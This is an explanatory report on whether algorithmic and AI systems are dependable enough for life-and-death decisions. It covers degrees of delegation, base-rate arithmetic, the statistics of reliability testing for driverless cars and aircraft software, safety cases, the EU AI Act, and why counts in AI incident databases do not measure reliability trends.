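# Trusting algorithms with life-and-death decisions: how dependable data-driven systems are, and whether they are improving

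## What is being delegated, and to what kind of system?

A data-driven system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems range from simple statistical scores, which add up weighted answers to a questionnaire, to large neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers set by training on examples. Police forces use them to rate the danger that a violent man will attack his partner again, hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse, companies use them to drive cars, and armed forces use them to propose targets. In *RAIDS*, a proposal for building such systems responsibly, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe data systems as turning from "information infrastructure into decision infrastructure". Institutions increasingly act on output that people once read before making up their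 minds.

This raises the questions of whether the systems are dependable enough for life-and-death decisions and whether they are becoming more dependable. These questions need separate answers, because a system can improve every year and still be unfit for its task.

What counts as failure also depends on the kind of system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. Suppose a risk score gives a woman a 10% chance of a further assault. Whether or not she is assaulted again, her case alone can't show that the score was wrong; error shows only across many women with the same score. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour", is easier to check, because a biopsy can often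 settle the individual case. A driving system makes a continuous stream of small adjustments, and the failures that matter most appear as collisions. A language model, which generates text in reply to text, accepts almost any request and may answer the same one differently each time, so there is often no agreed list of right answers to check it against.

Exposure, the amount of use by which one divides failures to get a rate, also differs between systems. It may be counted in women assessed, scans read, miles driven or tasks attempted. One failure in a thousand may be a very good record for scans, but it would be a dreadful one for miles if the failure is a collision. Improvement is also hard to judge because the systems keep changing. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once its makers alter the model or the tools around it.

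### Learned from data, not programmed by rules

In conventional safety engineering, engineers specify what a component must do, then check the component against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined whether the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles could accommodate machine learning, and found that learned components do not fit this approach. A set of training examples, which is necessarily incomplete, takes the place of the specification.

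Salay and colleagues use pedestrian detection as an example. An engineer can specify that a car must identify pedestrians, but nobody can write a complete rule for which patches of an image count as one, because people also crouch, push bicycles and carry large objects. A partial rule, such as discarding any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, only removes some false detections. Salay and colleagues suspect that rules can capture human categories only in part, and that learning from examples may therefore be the only way to build the function. If so, engineers use a data-driven system because they cannot write a full specification, however careful they are. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set leaves open what happens outside its examples.

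Errors in a learned system are therefore statistical. An engineer who finds a faulty line in programmed software can correct it and explain why the fault will not return, whereas developers of a learned component expect occasional failures and estimate how often they will happen. Salay and colleagues caution that this estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and that it refers to an unlimited run of inputs, so the error rate over any finite period on the road may be higher or lower. They add that even a representative training set may contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, because those cases are rare. Learned systems are also harder to repair, because retraining, even on the same examples, can produce a model with a different internal structure, and parts of the earlier safety assessment may not apply to it.

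### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output determine what people do, whether by law or by habit. Engineers have used scales to grade it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how companies describe human oversight, the levels usually differ in who acts first and whether the machine acts unless stopped or waits for an instruction. Five levels are enough for this report.

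At the lowest degree of delegation, the system only informs the person making the decision. A surgeon considering a donor liver can consult a risk index, an estimate of how transplants from similar donors turn out, and give it as much weight as she likes.

A system that ranks patients has more influence than it may seem to. Since March 2018, the British scheme has offered livers from donors with brain death to named patients (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Urgent and certain special cases come first, and after them a Transplant Benefit Score helps to set the order. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 recipient criteria and seven donor criteria to predict how much survival a patient would gain from the transplant. Surgeons may decline a liver, and sometimes do. In the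 donor records from 2016 to 2020 on which Mehew and colleagues built their model, 22% of the livers on offer from such donors were not transplanted. But surgeons cannot accept a liver that their patient is never offered, so for a patient far down the list, the ranking was in effect the decision. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* reports that patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The scheme may still do good overall. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years.

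Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of repeated violence against women, and the system only makes a recommendation. Officers question the victim and enter the answers, and VioGén gives a risk level from none to extreme, which the officers may raise manually. Steering assistance in a car has more control, because it turns the wheel unless the driver overrules it, and a taxi with nobody at the wheel acts alone.

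The degree to which a decision is formally delegated to a system can differ from the degree to which it is delegated in practice, and Spain's VioGén is the standard example. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), conducted without access to the system's code or data, reports that officers left the score unaltered 95% of the time, and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that each risk level carries its own protection measures, up to an alarm button for the victim. An unaltered score therefore largely determines how much protection a woman receives.

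The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study and predates the major overhaul of the programme that the Spanish government announced in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). A high rate of agreement also does not by itself show deference. If the scores were mostly sound, an officer who thought hard about every case would still leave most of them unchanged. Cases where other signs pointed to danger and the score did not are better evidence. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) states, relying on earlier work, that in most cases officers trusted the score despite warning signs. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when they should question it.

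The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same problem in consumer credit. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection regulation when a third party "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not claim an explanation from the agency, which had formally decided nothing, and the bank generally lacked the information to give one. The judgment concerns credit and does not settle the legal status of a police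 score or a hospital alarm, but its test can be used well beyond credit, since one can ask how strongly people draw on the output of any system.

### What "dependable" covers

In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" matters because people also trust systems without justification. Dependability in this sense covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

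Reliability is the probability that a system works correctly over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. NIST, the American standards institute, takes a closely related definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability figure that omits the amount of use or the conditions is therefore incomplete. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those on which developers built the system. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) gives an invented but plausible case of reliability without robustness. A phone app detects skin cancer very accurately in its developer's field tests, which draw mainly on data from northern Europe, but misses cancers on dark skin once millions of Americans rely on it.

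Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, whether or not the system does its task. A delivery robot that stops at every shadow it is unsure about may be safe, but it will rarely complete a delivery. A system can also do its task as designed and still be unsafe. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a wildfire is approaching and navigation apps send drivers down side roads because they have little traffic, as the designers intended. The roads are empty because the authorities have evacuated the neighbourhood.

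A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes a thousand diagnoses with 80% confidence, about 800 of them should be correct. Calibration is valuable because it helps a doctor decide when to look again, but it is not enough on its own. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a model that assigns everybody a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated for that population but useless for finding the people who are sick.

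### False alarms and base rates

A system that raises alarms can raise one when nothing is wrong (a false positive) or fail to raise one when something is wrong (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Developers can usually make one type of error less common, and the other more common, by changing the threshold for raising an alarm.

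Neither figure tells a nurse or a police officer how far to believe an alarm. For that one also needs the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people under examination. Suppose that a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that 1 person in 100 has the condition, and that 10,000 people undergo the check:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
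| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 1,080 alarms, 90 are right, or 1 in 12. The healthy group is so much larger than the sick one that a tenth of it swamps nine-tenths of the other. In general, the share of alarms that are right equals

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

If half of the people had the condition, the same formula would give 9 correct alarms in 10 for the same system. A hospital or police force therefore cannot assume its share of correct alarms will match that in a study where the condition was far more common. With a base rate of 1 in 100, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because the system in the table is correct for 90% of people, while one that never raised an alarm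 would be correct for 99%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 1 in 12 alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm triggers. If a nurse goes to check on the patient, eleven unnecessary visits may be worth making to find one patient in danger. If the output selects a target for a strike, the same rate is plainly unacceptable. How accurate a system must be therefore depends partly on how much of the decision is delegated to it.

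### How such systems fail

Arnold and Toner sort failures into those of robustness, specification and assurance. In an assurance failure, operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Dividing failures somewhat more finely separates causes that need different remedies.

A system has the wrong goal when its objective captures only part of what its makers want. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, power-plant software maximises profit during a heat wave and wrecks the turbines because its objective leaves out wear. Unfamiliar input differs from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Arnold and Toner imagine a missile-defence system that classifies an unusual glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches. A rare case, by contrast, falls within the conditions the system was built for, but occurs so rarely that the training data contain few examples of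 it.

A data fault is an error in the input. For example, a windstorm could damage a chemical plant's sensors, and the control software would keep reporting that the vents may stay open. A deliberate attack is an input, or a corruption of the training data, that someone designs to cause an error. Researchers have made advanced vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. Misuse of the output can do harm even when the system works as designed, as when a driver stops watching the road because the steering assistance has always kept the car in its lane.

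## How dependable must such a system be, and can testing show that it is?

Developers expect a learned system to fail occasionally, so someone has to decide how rare its failures must be. A regulator can set a fixed limit on the failure rate, or require the system to do better than the average person who now does the job, or better than a careful one. The choice determines how much evidence a developer needs, and no developer could collect enough by testing to show that a system meets the strictest limits.

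### Standards of acceptable risk

Civil aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four "safety integrity levels". For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4, the strictest, means fewer than one in 100 million. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits run from one failure in 10 demands at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

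A fixed limit is useful because it starts from the harm people are prepared to tolerate. It also works where no human does a comparable job, as with software that adjusts an aircraft's controls ten times a second. But nobody can derive the limit from first principles, and tolerance varies a good deal. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, puts the highest risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. By the same account, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. Astronauts choose to take that risk knowing the odds, while pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars.

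Judging a driving system against the average human driver avoids having to choose an acceptable death rate. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to government statistics cited in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. If a system causes fewer deaths per mile than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road leads to more deaths. This argument is strong, but it depends on which drivers the system replaces. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, so sober drivers are considerably safer than the average. Someone who never drinks and drives could therefore become less safe by switching to a system that is better than the average driver.

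Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard seems closer to what people expect of a professional, and it is fairer to those who already drive well. But no government records the miles or deaths of careful drivers separately, so their death rate has to be estimated. Removing 41% of the deaths and leaving the miles unchanged gives a crude estimate of about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Outside driving, even the average human error rate is often unknown. Few hospitals or police forces could say how often their staff miss a danger that a system is supposed to catch.

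### Failure-free testing and the rule of three

The simplest test is to run the system many times and see whether it fails. Suppose that each trial (a mile, a scan, a demand on a shutdown system) fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system as bad as p would get through them all with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

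n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, the denominator is very nearly −p, so n is about 3 ÷ p, a result known as the "rule of three". Equivalently, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. An alarm that has caught 300 sick patients out of 300 may therefore still miss 1 in 100.

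*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system with a true failure rate worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that the system is safe. The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout, and that the tester notices every failure.

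In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this formula to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Using the crude estimate for careful drivers instead would raise the distance to about 466 million miles.

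These figures are lower bounds, because they assume that nobody dies. One death would raise 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to answer more demanding questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
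|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The smaller the cars' safety advantage over human drivers, the more miles of testing are needed to show it. If the cars were only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be less safe than human drivers by the end.

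Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo's cars have driven well over 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But a company that drives most of its miles while carrying passengers learns how safe its cars are after releasing them. Kalra and Paddock are still right that test-driving cannot establish the risk of fatal crashes before cars are released.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft software would take far longer to test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. With a million copies, the wait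 would be about 14 months, but by then the software would be in general use.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways engineers hoped to avoid this problem. One was to fit a curve to how failures decline as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate it. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. But the later faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only when the software receives few inputs in use. A program that acts once a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight controls act at least ten times a second.

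Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Suppose there are three versions and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers who work separately may still make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Measuring very rare joint failures directly takes as long as measuring equally rare failures in a single program, so redundancy may make a system safer without making its safety any easier to prove.

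Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for t hours without failing and an assessor has no other useful knowledge, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. The assessor would therefore need a record of about a billion failure-free hours to have good reason to expect a billion more. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

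These arguments show that a test of feasible length cannot distinguish ultra-reliable software from software that is a thousand times worse. Software may well meet the aviation target, and some of it probably does. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up trying to establish it by experiment, and liked neither.

### How an update weakens the evidence

All these calculations are valid only if the system stays the same, but developers often change learned systems. An engineer may have good reason to think a new version is at least as safe as the old one, but miles driven by the old version are evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that this belief is justified.

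Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which, together with strong earlier evidence, is enough to claim human-level safety with 95% confidence. Its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed.

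The last, seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had strong independent grounds for believing that the first version was very safe, but knows only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to a new city, where the doubt is about how similar the roads are, not the software. Without good grounds for thinking an update harmless, a company that updates its cars every few weeks may never finish gathering evidence about any one version.

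### Evidence from outside the test

Few people now argue that testing alone can show that such a system is dependable enough. The replies to Kalra and Paddock, and to the older arguments about aircraft, add other evidence to the test results or change what is measured.

Bayesian reasoning gives credit for what engineers knew before the test. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious form of it, in which the assessor states only a belief that she can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method then assumes whatever else would make the conclusion least favourable. If nobody dies in the test, the worst case gives a 90% chance to a car that only just meets this goal and a 10% chance to one that is barely worse than human drivers. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test only has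 to multiply the odds by 19/9. With p for the human death rate and g for the goal, a hundredth of it, the miles required are

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (p − g)

or about 69 million, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. By the same formula, an assessor who began with 95% confidence would not need to test the car at all. The belief therefore needs justification, and Zhao and colleagues sensibly suggest fitting the car with a simple safety monitor that does not rely on machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means, but this supports high confidence only if the monitor detects the dangers that the learned part misses. The method also requires much more testing once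 people die. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20% better than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation.

Testers can also count crashes, which are more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, proposed this. Bishop estimated that it would require only about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. The proposal assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. If the software avoids minor bumps but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when the car is at full speed, the car could have a high death rate despite a low crash rate.

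Near misses are even more common, but harder to interpret. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a crash or braked for no reason. Salako and Muhammad explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that an assessor then has to work out what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on the model used. They also found that records that don't distinguish needless braking from failures to brake can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

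Simulation supplies almost unlimited miles. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on roads. Engineers can also make rare dangers more common in simulation and correct for this afterwards. If simulated children run into the road a thousand times more often than real ones do, engineers give each resulting failure a thousandth of the weight. This works if they know how often the danger really arises and if the simulated child looks and moves like a real one. Simulation cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to include, so it is better at finding faults than at showing that few remain.

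Under staged release, a regulator accepts that there will be little evidence at first and limits the system's use accordingly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, but there might be only about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to predict a whole lifetime without failure. Regulators initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those fly safely, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

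According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues regard this "confidence bootstrapping" as inevitable for driverless cars. It limits harm because a small fleet has few chances to cause any. Even cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause an average of only about 0.1 deaths per million miles. A million miles without a death is therefore very weak evidence about how deadly the cars are, and a regulator who enlarges the fleet after such a record is still relying mainly on other evidence.

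Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow release when the expected level of safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. They point out that this is a large departure from traditional safety engineering, which presumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and will need no further changes. Their approach assumes that the company reports failures honestly and can withdraw or repair the system in time, and it makes members of the public part of the experiment.

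A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evidence supports each claim in the argument. For a driverless car, the main claim might rest on claims about its braking, its ability to detect pedestrians and the company's response to incidents. Waymo, for example, assesses safety at the levels of architecture, behaviour and operation. Salako and Muhammad describe an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers must also look for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might fail.

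A safety case can include evidence that can't be put into a formula, such as a design review, and it lets critics see which assumption the conclusion depends on most. But its quality depends on who writes and checks it, because a company that wants to sell a product has an incentive to believe its own argument. The document can also look complete even if it omits a hazard that nobody thought of.

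### Certifying a learned component

Certification rules in aviation, rail and the car industry rely on a written specification, which learned components lack. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, so without full requirements they have little to trace. Reading the code does not help much either, because a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers that mean little on their own.

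Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests run. In a simple neural network, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run all the code and still show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

Flawless programming does not guarantee a correct result either. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and other specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries describe how the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training examples may be a poor sample of the world, and training may settle on a solution that is not the best available. They limit their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they consider a reasonable first step towards certification. A system that kept learning in use would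 also change after its assessment.

Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, deals with faults, and that other standards now supplement it. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence, and UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence in a safety case. These standards make it harder for a developer to overlook a type of evidence, but they do not shorten the testing needed to measure a very low failure rate.

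### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime and systems that triage emergency patients. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests measures such as backups. If the system keeps learning in use, they must guard against biased output feeding back into it.

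The Act sets no failure rate and does not specify whether the benchmark is the average or the careful human. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, which leaves much to their judgment and to the technical standards that accompany the law. The Act does take account of updates by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. In this assessment, a provider shows that the system meets the requirements.

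These duties are not yet in force, because an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as the police and triage tools, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own approval rules, and the Act does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes.

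## How can one tell whether dependability is rising or falling?

If nobody can prove that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a regulator might accept evidence that it fails less often each year, but few operators of data-driven systems could provide it. To show a trend, an operator has to count the failures in two periods, divide each count by the amount of use in that period, and either keep the definition of failure and the operating conditions the same or correct for any changes.

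Failure counts depend on how failures are defined and whether anyone notices them, so they can change even when the system does not. In tests of driverless cars, researchers often count a "disengagement", when automated driving stops and the safety driver takes over, as a failure. If a company tells its safety drivers to take over sooner, its failure count rises although the software has not changed. When a hospital alarm fails to warn staff about a patient who is getting worse, they may never learn of the miss unless they later compare the patient's notes with the system's output. A hospital that starts making this comparison will seem to have a worse system than before.

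Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, is often the hardest figure to get. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that for most types of harm from AI, data on use do not exist or are not public. The conditions of use also change, for instance when a hospital extends an alarm from its wards to its emergency department.

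### What the incident databases count

Without such records, people often use counts of news reports to judge the trend. The AI Incident Database, run by an American non-profit organisation, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives the database's total for 2025 as 362 incidents, up from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 the annual total was below 100.

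The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies stories about AI, and language models sort them into incidents (which did harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average the monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times the other database's total for 2025. The count therefore depends heavily on who collects the incidents and how.

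Neither total is a count of unreliable systems. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, writes that the database's founders chose the word "incident" because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have excluded intended harm. When a criminal imitates a celebrity's face to sell a fake investment, for example, the tool works as he intends. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the 126 incidents then in the database and could relate 72 to reliability, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. The mix has changed since then. TIME found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, and that since 2023 incidents with deepfake videos (convincing AI-made imitations of real people) had outnumbered those with self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.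 Only 18 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 fall under physical-world autonomy, robotics and safety.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described two conversations and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries covered a single person, while others were composite accounts, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither increase measures the change in chatbots' failure rate, because people also had many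 more conversations with them in 2025.

### More use and more reporting

The number of incidents in a database is roughly

use × failures per use × share of failures reported

Only the second factor, failures per use, concerns dependability. The database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming editors found the same share of failures in both years, failures per use fell by about 22% if use doubled, but rose by about 24% if use grew by only 25%. Nobody knows how much use grew across everything the database covers, so the direction of the trend is uncertain. Total harm can also grow while systems become more dependable. If use triples and the failure rate halves, there are 50% more failures.

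Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident reports can show a trend even when reporting is poor, as long as the share of failures reported stays the same. If newspapers cover one failure in ten every year, twice as many reports mean twice as many failures. This is right, but the databases do not meet the condition. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, came across reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo in 2026, then searched older local news coverage. As a result, about 15 incidents in one batch of 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 also includes fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria that date from 2023 and 2024.

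Because of these additions, totals for past years keep changing. The additions also depend on money, since McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) lists adding new incidents among the work that donations pay for. Editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for that quarter (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November 2026 they had added another 210, bringing the numbers to 1828. Some of this acceleration may well be real, but it could also come from more thorough searching. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier entries to make the series consistent.

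New laws could raise the counts further. Mengesha and colleagues find that existing duties to report AI incidents are narrow and do not require authorities to publish the reports together. If governments extend these duties, more failures will be reported, whether or not the systems become less dependable. Driverless cars are an exception, because American regulators already require companies to report crashes.

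One way to correct for media interest is to divide the number of AI incidents by the amount of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, reports that this ratio has stayed stable while the number of incidents has risen, and the OECD states on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This is good evidence that rising totals partly reflect rising attention. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. More stories about company valuations, for example, would lower the ratio even if no system became safer.

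*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries a closer substitute in a study of 296 deepfake incidents. It adjusts the incident count for media attention and for the availability of deepfake tools, which it estimates from the "stars" that programmers give to software projects on the website GitHub. The raw count surged in 2023, but the trend in the adjusted count changes about a year earlier, in March 2022. However, stars measure how popular a tool is with programmers, not how many videos people make with it.

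Surveys do not rely on press reports. In one by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. But the organisations were reporting on themselves, and these percentages are not adjusted for how much more they used AI in the second year.

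### When the average moves the wrong way

Dividing failures by use is not enough if the kind of use changes. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 100 million miles a year. In the first year it drives mostly on easy roads. In the second, the company moves many cars to harder roads, and its engineers cut the crash rate by a fifth on both kinds:

| | Easy roads | Hard roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
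| Year one, miles | 90 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Year one, crashes | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Year one, crashes per million miles | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Year two, miles | 50 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Year two, crashes | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Year two, crashes per million miles | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |

The average rises by 71% even though the cars are safer on every road they use, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A change in the mix of roads can also work in the company's favour. If the cars had not improved but had spent the second year entirely on easy roads, the average would have fallen from 1.4 to 1.

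The usual correction is to apply the second year's rates to the first year's miles. This gives 72 crashes on easy roads and 40 on hard ones, or 1.12 per million miles, which is a fifth below 1.4, as it should be. This works only if the company recorded miles and crashes separately for each kind of road, and if the categories capture what makes driving hard. If the second year's hard roads include snow for the first time, there is no earlier rate to compare. Hospitals face the same difficulty when an alarm starts to cover sicker patients.

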